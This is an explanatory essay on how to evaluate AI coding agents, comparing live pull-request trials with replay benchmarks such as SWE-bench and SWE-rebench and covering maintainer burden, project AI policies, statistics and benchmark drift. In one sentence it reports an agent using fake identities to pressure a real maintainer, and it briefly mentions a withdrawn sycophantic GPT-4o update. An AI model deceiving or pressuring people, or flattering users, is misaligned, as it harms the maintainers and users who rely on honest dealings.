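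Most published review times measure how long the submitter waited, not how much time the reviewer spent. Codex's pull requests often got quick decisions, probably because the people who ran the agent merged many of them themselves. Outsiders can wait much longer. When researchers sent patches to Linux maintainers in August 2020, the first replies took from a few hours to a week.

Supervision takes the evaluator's time. Repairnator's team and XBOW's staff checked everything before sending it. But if a faulty patch gets through, it harms the project and its users. The team behind RPCS3, a PlayStation 3 emulator, complains that untested AI code sometimes gets merged and breaks the program for everyone (Time Extension, *Learn How To Code*, 2026). A patch might also contain code that the project has no right to distribute.

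Reviewing an AI's work can also be discouraging. Godot (2026), a free game engine project, explains that its reviewers put up with tedious work partly because they are teaching someone who may become a maintainer. They lose that reward if their advice goes to a machine.

### How projects have responded

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, examined the rules on AI contributions in 67 prominent projects and communities as of February 2026. Fourteen mainly prohibited such contributions, 40 allowed them under conditions such as disclosure, and 13 relied on their ordinary quality standards. Half of the repositories in the sample had adopted their rules since about November 2025.

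Yang and colleagues looked for projects that had rules, so these proportions don't describe open source as a whole. They started with GitHub's 800 most-starred repositories, removed those that weren't software, and found explicit AI rules in only 37.

Projects that allow AI help may still refuse an agent's work. About 43% of the projects that set conditions also refuse some kinds of AI contribution outright, such as pull requests written entirely by AI. Including the prohibitionist group, about 30 of the 67 projects refuse at least some AI contributions.

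Projects ban AI-generated code for different reasons. QEMU, which makes software for running virtual machines, declines such code because its copyright status is unsettled. Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests* reports that COSMIC, a desktop environment for Linux, used to require contributors to disclose AI use and now bans AI-generated code, comments and descriptions, mainly because of the extra review work. Godot announced in July 2026 that it would ban autonomous agents and substantial AI-written code. It also said that anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests would need permission to propose new features, which would affect every new account, human or AI.

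Other projects rely on disclosure. RPCS3 may close an agent's pull request without review unless the description identifies which parts AI wrote and what testing a person did. In April 2026, Linux formalised rules that allow AI help if contributors disclose it and take responsibility for the code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Reddit’s r/opensource bans AI-made and AI-focused projects, also bans non-English speakers*. Such rules depend on contributors' honesty. When curl added a question about AI to its form for security reports, people admitted to using it in three or four reports and then stopped saying so, Brockmeier writes.

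GitHub has added controls of its own. Since February 2026, projects have been able to turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators. In June, GitHub began letting them cap how many pull requests each outsider can have open at once, and an agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Projects can now also stop outsiders from opening issues, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026).

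GitHub reports that developers now merge over 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023. These figures cover the whole site, so they don't show how much volunteers' workload has grown.

These restrictions make live evaluation harder. An evaluator who follows the rules can test an agent only in projects that still accept its work. Those projects may be unusually friendly to AI, so its merge rate there may not apply to other projects. The evaluator could stay within each project's cap by spreading 500 pull requests over many projects, but GitHub is exploring ways to catch accounts that do this.

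### Two experiments on reviewers

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux through small, harmless-looking patches. They sent patches to maintainers under two false names, without asking for consent. One maintainer thought the sender was a beginner and explained how to correct the patch, according to the Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021).

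None of the three flawed patches got into Linux. The advisory board takes this as a sign that review worked. The program committee of the conference that had accepted Wu and Lu's paper is more cautious, because maintainers may have rejected the patches for reasons other than the planted flaws (IEEE S&P'21 Program Committee, 2021). A fourth patch was meant to be flawed but turned out to be correct, and Linux accepted it. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well reviewers detect hidden flaws.

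Wu and Lu consulted their university's ethics board only after the conference had accepted the paper. The board decided that the study was not research on human subjects, but the programme committee later found that the board had received too little detail. Wu and Lu did not debrief the maintainers. According to LWN, a Linux news site, they said in their defence that the experiment had introduced no bugs and had fixed three real ones, though they regretted the wasted time.

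In April 2021, the same research group sent more poor patches. These were apparently honest attempts, but maintainers no longer trusted the group. Linux developers re-reviewed 435 of the university's past changes, found 349 correct and marked 39 for repair. At half an hour each, reviewing all 435 would take about 218 hours, nearly as long as in the example with 500 pull requests. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it, and the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) apologised for the extra work.

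In 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, got permission before submitting three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The workshop's organisers and the conference's leaders agreed to the experiment, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as arranged beforehand, because an AI had written it.

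The arrangement protected the reviewers and kept the paper out of the scientific record. It also meant that the reviewers' work on the three papers could not lead to a publication, so they were giving their time to an experiment. Repairnator's team, by contrast, meant every patch to be useful, but the developers thought they were dealing with a person.

Some live tests in 2026 reached people who had not agreed to take part. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that in one case an agent had used fake identities to pressure a real maintainer.

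### When is a live trial justified?

Open-source projects invite patches from strangers, but under the Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines*, this removes the need to ask for consent only in some cases. Developers have already consented to receive contributions made in good faith, but not deliberately flawed ones. Researchers may freely study public records, but they need developers' explicit agreement for active research on their behaviour.

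On that view, an evaluator could submit an AI's genuine fix to Linux, disclose the AI's role in it, and later record whether it was merged. Sending maintainers different descriptions of the same fix to see which is more persuasive would be an experiment on them and would require their consent. Other projects may have stricter rules.

The case for live trials is that they need not be a burden if the work is useful and welcome. Maintainers would have to review a person's fix too, and a good fix saves them from writing one. The net effect on their time is:

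time saved = number of pull requests × (merge rate × time saved by each merged fix − review time)

Suppose each merged fix saves a maintainer two hours and each review takes 30 minutes. The project then breaks even at a merge rate of 25%. With 500 pull requests, it would save 350 hours at a merge rate of 60% and lose 150 hours at 10%. The maintainers in METR's study accepted about 21% of all the AI's attempts, and at that rate the project would lose 40 hours. They accepted about 37% of the patches that had passed the hidden tests, which would save 120 hours. Newer agents would probably do better, but merged patches that later need repair would reduce the saving, and a feature that nobody wanted would save no time.

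The argument therefore holds only if the project allows AI contributions and wants the particular change, and the evaluator has good reason to expect a merge rate above the break-even point. A named person also has to answer the reviewers' questions and repair the patch if it fails later. If several trials target the same project, the project may run out of reviewers even though each trial looks harmless by itself.

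An evaluator can take on some of the burden. The Linux guidelines recommend that first-time contributors have someone else vet a patch privately before they send it. Evaluators can also pay reviewers, as METR did. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each security report and paying back $20 if the flaw is real, so anyone whose reports are right less than half the time would lose money.

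Vetting the agent's work privately before submitting it wastes less of the maintainers' time, but the merge rate then partly reflects the person who vetted it, as with Repairnator. To learn what the agent can do alone, the evaluator would have to send its unvetted work to reviewers who have agreed to read it and, preferably, are paid to do so.

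## Can a live result be repeated and compared?

Suppose a live trial has willing reviewers and full disclosure, and projects merge 350 of an agent's 500 pull requests, or 70%. Other researchers could re-run the test by giving the same agent the same 500 issues, to see how much of the result was luck. They could repeat the study with 500 new issues chosen by the same rules, to see whether the 70% holds beyond the original issues. They could also compare systems by giving a second agent an equal chance, to see which one does better.

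Replay evaluations allow all three checks. Live trials normally rule out the re-run and make the comparison much more expensive.

### How much a re-run changes

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and sampling setting ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Scores still varied when they turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, partly because the computers that run a model don't always do the arithmetic in exactly the same way.

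Results on individual tasks vary much more. With one scaffold, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks on average. In five attempts, it would solve 76.2% at least once but only 49.1% every time, so about 27% of the tasks would have mixed results. In a live trial, the agent could write five patches for an issue, but the project's maintainers would normally judge only one.

Repeating the runs doesn't remove the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the AI's chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks. In that case, re-running the tasks would remove at most two thirds of the variance in the score, and reducing the rest would take more tasks.

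### Why a live issue works only once

GitHub automatically closes an issue when a maintainer merges a pull request linked to it, according to GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue*. Projects can now turn this off, as GitHub's *Users can now choose whether merging linked pull requests automatically closes the issue* (2025) explains. But keeping the issue open wouldn't make a live test repeatable, because the code already contains a fix.

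A rejection leaves the bug in place, but the next agent can read the rejected patch and the maintainer's objections. The maintainer has also seen one patch and may judge the next against it. METR could test for this second effect because its maintainers reviewed different patches for the same issue in successive rounds. Acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per round, with a standard error of 3.7. This shows no clear effect, as the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 9.

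If two agents' patches are submitted together, the project will merge at most one, so an acceptable patch can be rejected because the other is slightly better. Bounties and freelance jobs have the same limit, since a second report of a flaw is a duplicate and a client normally pays for a job once.

### How many submissions a comparison needs

Two agents in a live trial therefore need different issues, and one may get easier issues by chance. The standard formula for comparing two rates, which the software library described in *evalci* (2026) uses, gives the number of submissions needed:

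submissions per system = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true acceptance rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap, known as the test's power. For rates of 70% and 75%, the result is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 independent submissions per system. At half an hour per review, the 2,500 submissions for two systems would take maintainers 1,250 hours.

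A replay needs far fewer tasks because both systems can attempt the same ones. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the gap between them. Suppose two systems attempt 500 tasks and disagree on 59, or about 12%. System A solves 42 of the 59 and system B solves the other 17, so A leads by 25 tasks, or five points:

standard error of the gap = √(59 − 25² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 = 1.5 points

The lead is about 3.3 standard errors, which would rarely happen by luck. If the systems had scored 75% and 70% on separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the same lead would be 1.8 standard errors.

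The following table shows the sample needed for 80% power, with the weaker system at 70% in the live trial and 12% disagreement in the replay:

| True gap | Live submissions per system | Shared replay tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 points | 8,080 | 2,350 |
| 5 points | 1,250 | 370 |
| 10 points | 290 | 90 |

The advantage shrinks if the systems disagree more often. At 30% disagreement, a five-point lead on 500 tasks is about 2 standard errors. Disagreement can also be much lower than 12%. When Dan and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.3 with two different scaffolds on their 642 tasks, the results differed on 36. One scaffold won 21 of these and the other won 15, a gap of 0.9 points that could easily be due to chance.

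These calculations assume that results are independent, but pull requests to the same project often share reviewers and rules. Suppose an evaluator sends 25 pull requests to each of 50 projects, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,250 submissions then estimate the overall merge rate only as precisely as about 370 independent ones would. Sending both agents' work to the same projects would cancel much of this error when comparing the agents.

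Benchmarks can have the same problem. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from only 12 projects, so the 3.3 standard errors in the example could be too optimistic for it.

Small live studies give very imprecise estimates of a system's true rate. Repairnator's 42% came from five merges in 12 submissions, which is consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 68%. Even two studies with 500 independent submissions each and the same true rate of 70% would differ by more than 5.7 points about one time in 20, so a repeat that found 66% would not contradict an original result of 70%.

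### Why a second live study may differ

A larger sample reduces the effect of luck, but a second study may also face different conditions, most obviously different reviewers. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021) describes a patch for Qt, a toolkit for building applications, that one reviewer approved and another blocked because its scope was too narrow. The reviewers discussed it for five days without agreeing, and the contributor later abandoned it.

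In *VeeReview* (2026), people who labelled 25 pull requests agreed only slightly more often than chance, scoring 0.154 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were classifying the work rather than deciding whether to merge it, so maintainers may agree more. But METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of fixes that their projects had already merged, so a second reviewer could easily change a result.

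The submitter's standing also affects acceptance. Tsay and colleagues (2014), whom Qi and colleagues cite, examined 659,501 pull requests and found that an author's history with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. An agent's record of past merges also predicts acceptance. That record grows during a trial, so the agent's hundredth submission to a project may be more likely to be accepted than its first. Someone who repeats the study from a new account starts without that record.

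Projects also change their rules. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found 281 policies on AI contributions among popular projects and tracked 92 policy files over time. Half of those files had already changed, for example to tighten quality controls or clarify what contributors must disclose. Some projects no longer accept outside work. The web browser project Ladybird refuses pull requests from anyone who isn't a maintainer, according to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), though AI may not be the only reason. A repeat study that has to leave out such projects covers a different population.

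Finally, the tested version of the AI may no longer be available. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of release, and Cursor can replace its coding model several times a day. A live trial takes weeks or months, so an evaluator who uses a product under its public name may test several versions without knowing it.

### Replays also drift

A replay can change over time because it depends on software that other people maintain. A task may download a package that has since changed or disappeared, so that even the reference fix fails. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that four reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified now fail because of data or infrastructure errors. In SWE-Bench Pro, 15 reference fixes were invalid and nine ran past the time limit. Evaluators can prevent some failures by pinning each package to an exact version, as *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical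 Report* (2026) describes for one task.

Task sets also change, as when Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the others don't work reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that its exclusions hardly affect scores.

Changes to the agent software can matter much more. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, its software environments and its limits on how much text a model could process, and scores rose significantly. It re-tested key models and now leaves older results out of its main graph. A new network rule can also have a large effect, as Dan and colleagues found when they blocked GitHub.

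In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how revising Terminal-Bench 2.0 changed agents' scores. The benchmark has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Tests grade the tasks much as in SWE-bench, though the tasks don't come from merged fixes. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 tasks, including 12 affected by outside changes since the release, and ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points and agents moved by up to three places in the ranking, but the overall order stayed very similar.

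Five tasks whose tests had been rejecting valid solutions accounted for about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks, so most of the change didn't come from expired software. One of the 28, for example, required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, but the original instructions didn't mention this.

Time limits also affect comparisons. With GPT-5.4, the coding tool Codex scored about 20 points higher than a simpler scaffold under Terminal-Bench's normal limits. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed 32 times as much time, most of that lead disappeared. The simpler scaffold had scored lower mainly because it was slower, so changing a leaderboard's time limit could change its ranking even if the agents stayed the same.

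Still, evaluators can correct for drift more easily in a replay than in a live trial. They can run the same agents on both versions of the replay, as Buchanan and colleagues did, or regrade saved patches after a company has withdrawn the model that wrote them. In a live trial, they can't ask this year's maintainers to recreate last year's decisions. A numbered release with a public list of changes also lets readers see which scores are comparable.

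### What a live study should publish

Other researchers usually can't re-run a live study, so they need enough information to check its analysis and repeat the method on new issues. They first need a dated plan, published before the first submission. The plan should name the projects, the rule for choosing issues, the number of submissions, the comparisons to make and the definition of success. It should also set how long to wait for a response. Otherwise, the evaluator could count an unanswered pull request as a failure or exclude it, depending on which makes the results look better.

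Planning the number of submissions in advance matters because an evaluator who checks the results every week and stops at the first significant gap will report false gaps far more than 5% of the time. A plan also makes it harder to hide an awkward result. *VeeReview* set a minimum agreement score of 0.61 for its human raters in advance, so readers can see that their actual score of 0.154 clearly failed.

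The evaluator should publish the full list of attempts, including failures. Each entry should include the exact model version, the scaffold, the instructions and the limits on time and spending. Full logs of the agent's actions remain useful after the model is no longer available. Dan and colleagues released all 5,778 logs from their comparison of scaffolds.

The study should also disclose every human edit and exclusion. METR, for example, reported its edits to the patches and the roughly 2% it excluded as corrupted. Small interventions like these may not affect the conclusion, but readers need to know about them to judge whether they do.

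The reasons for each decision are harder to collect. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of the rejected performance fixes they studied. An evaluator should publish the reviewer's own words where they exist. If researchers sort the reasons into categories, at least two people should do it separately and report how often they agree.

Publishing the result of each submission, labelled by project, lets others calculate the uncertainty. Miller recommends reporting the number of tasks, the number of groups of related tasks and the standard error beside every score. The report should also give the standard error of the difference between two systems' scores when both attempted the same tasks.

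Some records can't be public immediately. A bug bounty report could help attackers until the company has fixed the flaw, and a freelance client may not want strangers to read private messages. The evaluator can publish the counts and outcomes at once, release the bug reports after the fixes, and let an independent auditor inspect the rest.

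## Which designs combine past outcomes with live decisions?

A live issue can be used as a test only once, but software projects open new ones every day. Evaluators can use these new issues to keep a replay up to date, to test an AI before anyone has published the answer, or to collect a few real decisions for correcting a replay's errors.

### Refilling a replay with recent issues

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, describe SWE-bench-Live, a Microsoft benchmark that they planned to refill every month. The slowest part of building such a benchmark is getting each old version of the software to run, which people did by hand for SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues automated the whole process:

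1. A program collects issues that a pull request resolved, provided the pull request also changed the project's tests.
2. An AI agent reads the project's setup instructions and installs the software, using only packages that existed at the time of the code snapshot.
3. Another agent runs the tests and sends the installation back for more work if they fail.
4. The program picks out the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests as for SWE-bench, but runs them several times and drops any task with inconsistent results.

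The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, all based on issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025. The agent OpenHands, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 19.25% of them. With the same settings it solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents have become too closely fitted to the older benchmark, but some of their results suggest other causes. The success rate hardly changed between issues from early 2024 and early 2025, though a model released in February 2025 had more opportunity to train on the older fixes. The agent solved 22.96% of the new tasks from eight projects that SWE-bench also uses, and 18.89% of those from other projects. That difference is small enough to be chance, so familiarity with the projects can't explain much of the gap between the benchmarks. A more likely cause is that nobody screened the new tasks by hand. Some are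 also large, and the agent solved fewer than 10% of the tasks whose reference fix changed more than 100 lines.

SWE-rebench (Badertdinov et al.) refills its tasks in a similar way, but its developers also run all the models themselves. They run each model five times with the same scaffold and mark any result that includes tasks older than the model. They screen tasks with a language model trained on the expert ratings from SWE-bench Verified, rather than with human reviewers. The language model agreed with the experts on whether the tests were fair in 67% of cases, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer, so many unfair tests probably get through.

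Badertdinov and colleagues also ran 13 model configurations on tasks from January 2025 and from March and April 2025. Nine did better on the newer tasks and four did worse. Most changes were under two points, though GPT-4.1 fell from 31.1% to 26.7% and Llama 4 Maverick rose from 8.5% to 12.2%.

Scores moved much more a year later. The table compares January 2026 scores, as given by Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* and the news site AI-Radar, with the February scores on the leaderboard of SWE-rebench (2026):

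| Model | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% | +12.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% | 58.7% | +17.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

These are the same models a month apart, so the rise isn't progress in AI. SWE-rebench had removed a limit of 80 steps per task, stopped giving models worked examples, and, for some tasks, started supplying the names of functions that the tests call. The February tasks may also have been easier. Because these changes came together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

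Claude Opus 4.6 led the February set with 65.3%. SWE-rebench reports a standard error of 0.66 points for this score, which covers only the variation between the five runs. The choice of that month's 57 tasks contributes a further standard error of about 6 points. SWE-rebench has since moved to larger, less frequent batches, starting with 110 tasks from March to May 2026, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*. This lowers the standard error from the choice of tasks to about 4.5 points.

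### Finishing the system before the issues exist

Even a recent task has a public fix by the time evaluators use it, so an AI system could have memorised the fix or could look it up. The K Prize, a contest funded by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, prevented both. Entrants submitted complete systems by 12 March 2025. The organisers then built the test from GitHub issues that appeared after that date and ran the frozen systems on it without internet access.

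TechCrunch reported the results of the first round in July 2025. The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, received $50,000 for a system that solved 7.5% of the issues. The best systems at the time scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified.

Contamination may not explain all of that gap, because the contest differed in other ways too. Entrants had to use open models on limited hardware, which ruled out the systems at the top of the SWE-bench leaderboard. The scoring also penalised wrong patches and let systems skip issues, so a careful entrant would attempt only a few. To measure the effect of contamination, the organisers would have had to run the same frozen systems, under the same rules, on older issues as well.

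Freezing is also impractical for most commercial models because they run on their developers' servers, where an outsider can't check that a model has stayed the same. And the K Prize still relied on tests from the human fix, so errors in those tests remained in the score.

### Running on open issues and waiting for the human fix

An evaluator can get similar protection for a commercial model by recording its answers before the real ones exist:

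1. Draw open issues at random from a project's list, leaving out any that already have a proposed fix.
2. Run the agent on each issue and save its patch. Publish a cryptographic hash of the patch, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.
3. Send nothing to the project, and wait for a period fixed in advance.
4. If the project merges a person's fix, run its tests on the saved patch. If the maintainers close the issue as a duplicate or an unwanted request, count the agent as correct if it proposed no change.

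This takes none of the maintainers' time. It also covers issues that never lead to a fix, which ordinary benchmarks leave out. The developer can't tune the model to the answers, because nobody has written them yet.

The main difficulty is that many issues stay open. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent on 200 issues, and after six months the project has fixed 70, closed 50 without a change and left 80 open. If the agent was right on 60 of the 120 settled issues, its score is 50%. Its success rate on all 200 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on the 80 still open. Projects probably settle clear and urgent issues first, so the 120 are unlikely to be a fair sample.

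Withholding a good patch of the agent's also means that a volunteer may spend an evening writing the same thing. If the patch fixes a security flaw, keeping it from users for six months would be hard to defend, so the evaluator should report it privately and drop it from the test.

### Bringing in the maintainers

After the project merges the human fix, the evaluator could pay maintainers to review the AI's saved patch without telling them who wrote it, as METR did with older issues. The project's automated checks should still run on such recent code, but maintainers are more likely to remember a fix they merged last month, so it is harder to hide which patch a person wrote.

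To get real merges, the evaluator needs projects that have opted in. Each project would list issues it wants fixed and limit the number of pull requests per week. The evaluator would randomly assign these issues to agents and people, submit the work and have the agents respond to review comments. If the project's rules allow it, maintainers could agree in advance to receive some AI-written pull requests without knowing which ones.

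This design includes rounds of revision and ends in a decision that has real consequences for the project. But projects that volunteer are probably friendlier to AI than most, and they may offer mainly small, clear issues that they think an agent can handle.

### Correcting a large replay with a small live sample

An evaluator who has a large replay and a few human decisions can combine them:

corrected rate = replay average on all tasks + average of (live result − replay result) on the sampled tasks

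Each result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A patch that passes the tests but that reviewers reject contributes −1 to the second average, one that fails the tests but that reviewers accept contributes +1, and the rest contribute 0. The method comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which shows how to combine many easily obtained predictions, here the test results, with a few reliable measurements.

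The standard error depends on both parts:

standard error = √(variance of the differences ÷ number of sampled tasks + variance of the replay results ÷ number of replay tasks)

Suppose an agent passes 80% of 1,000 replay tasks. Reviewers judge its patches for 100 randomly sampled tasks, and 82 of those patches had passed the tests. The reviewers reject 13 of the passing patches and accept one that failed, so they accept 70%, which is 12 points below the sample's 82% pass rate. Subtracting 12 points from the pass rate on all 1,000 tasks gives a corrected rate of 68%.

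The differences have a variance of 0.14 − 0.12² = 0.1256, and the replay results have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error is therefore √(0.1256 ÷ 100 + 0.16 ÷ 1,000), or 3.8 points. Using the 100 reviews alone would give 70% with a standard error of 4.6 points. To reach 3.8 points without the replay, the evaluator would need about 148 reviews. (The formula treats the sample and the replay as independent. If the 100 tasks come from the same 1,000, the standard error is slightly smaller.)

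If the reviewers instead reject 34 of the passing patches and accept two that failed, they accept 50 in total. The average difference is then −32 points, and the corrected rate is 48%. The variance of the differences rises to 0.36 − 0.32² = 0.2576, which gives a standard error of 5.2 points. The reviews alone would give 50% with a standard error of 5.0 points, so the correction makes the estimate slightly less precise.

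The simple correction helps only when tests and reviewers mostly agree. With these sample sizes, the reviewers' acceptance rate must be more than 55 percentage points higher for passing patches than for failing ones. The rates are 84% and 6% in the first case, a gap of 78 points, and 59% and 11% in the second, a gap of 48. METR's maintainers accepted about 37% of passing patches, so the gap could not have reached 55 points, and an evaluator with METR's data would do better to use the reviews alone.

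A refinement called PPI++ (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) gives the replay less weight when it predicts the reviews poorly. In the second case the best weight is about 0.43, which gives an estimate of 49% with a standard error of 4.7 points. This is a small improvement on the reviews alone, and it requires nothing extra if the replay already exists.

The method needs a test result and a human decision for the same patch, and it is hard to get both from real merges. If a project merges the AI's patch, nobody writes a human fix, so there are no hidden tests to run. Maintainers of projects that opt in could write tests before they see the patch, but this adds to their work. Paying people to review saved patches is easier, but the corrected rate then estimates what paid reviewers would accept.

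Each agent also needs its own sample, because a correction of −12 points for one agent may be wrong for another. METR found that some models' passing patches had mainly functional faults, while other models' passing patches fell short on code quality.

### Which design suits which purpose?

To track progress, an evaluator needs tasks of constant difficulty. A fixed replay provides that until models solve nearly all of it, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, which Vals AI has archived. A refilled replay avoids this by adding new tasks, but scores from different batches aren't comparable. GLM-4.7's 58.7% in February looks better than GPT-5.2's 51.0% in January, though GPT-5.2 beat it in both months. Running several older models on every new batch mostly solves this problem, because the evaluator can then report a new model's lead over them. A small sample of human reviews each year would also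 show whether the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers is changing.

Comparing two systems requires running both on the same recent tasks under the same rules, ideally in a batch of several hundred. Similar overall scores can still hide large differences. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues report 94.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.2% for Claude Sonnet 5, but on a subset of 51 hard tasks, Gemini scored 58.8% and Sonnet 88.2%. Sonnet therefore failed more of the easier tasks, and the better choice depends on how hard the buyer's tasks are. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audits, its checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset. Buyers could then see whether a system's lead depends on faulty tasks.

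A company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs evidence from its own code. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds replay tasks from records of developers working with coding agents. Its system groups the conversations and code changes that served one goal, writes a single task description from them, and creates new tests. It then writes criteria for code quality and drops the task if the code the developers kept doesn't meet them. In 87.6% of the tasks, some requirements came up only after the developer's opening message.

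The company's developers audited tasks made from their own work and endorsed over 94% of the task boundaries, descriptions and quality criteria. This is good evidence that the tasks resemble the job, but the developers did not judge the agents' solutions. The best of 12 setups solved 39.3% of the 242 tasks in a public version. Changing the software around a model changed its score by up to 8.4 points, so a company should test the exact setup it plans to use.

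A replay like this can narrow the choice to one or two agents. The company can then give them a random sample of new tasks and let its usual reviewers decide what to merge. It already pays those reviewers and can ask for their consent. It can also record how long each review takes and which merged changes need repair. Both matter as much as the merge rate, because an agent isn't worth deploying if its patches take longer to check and repair than people would take to write them.
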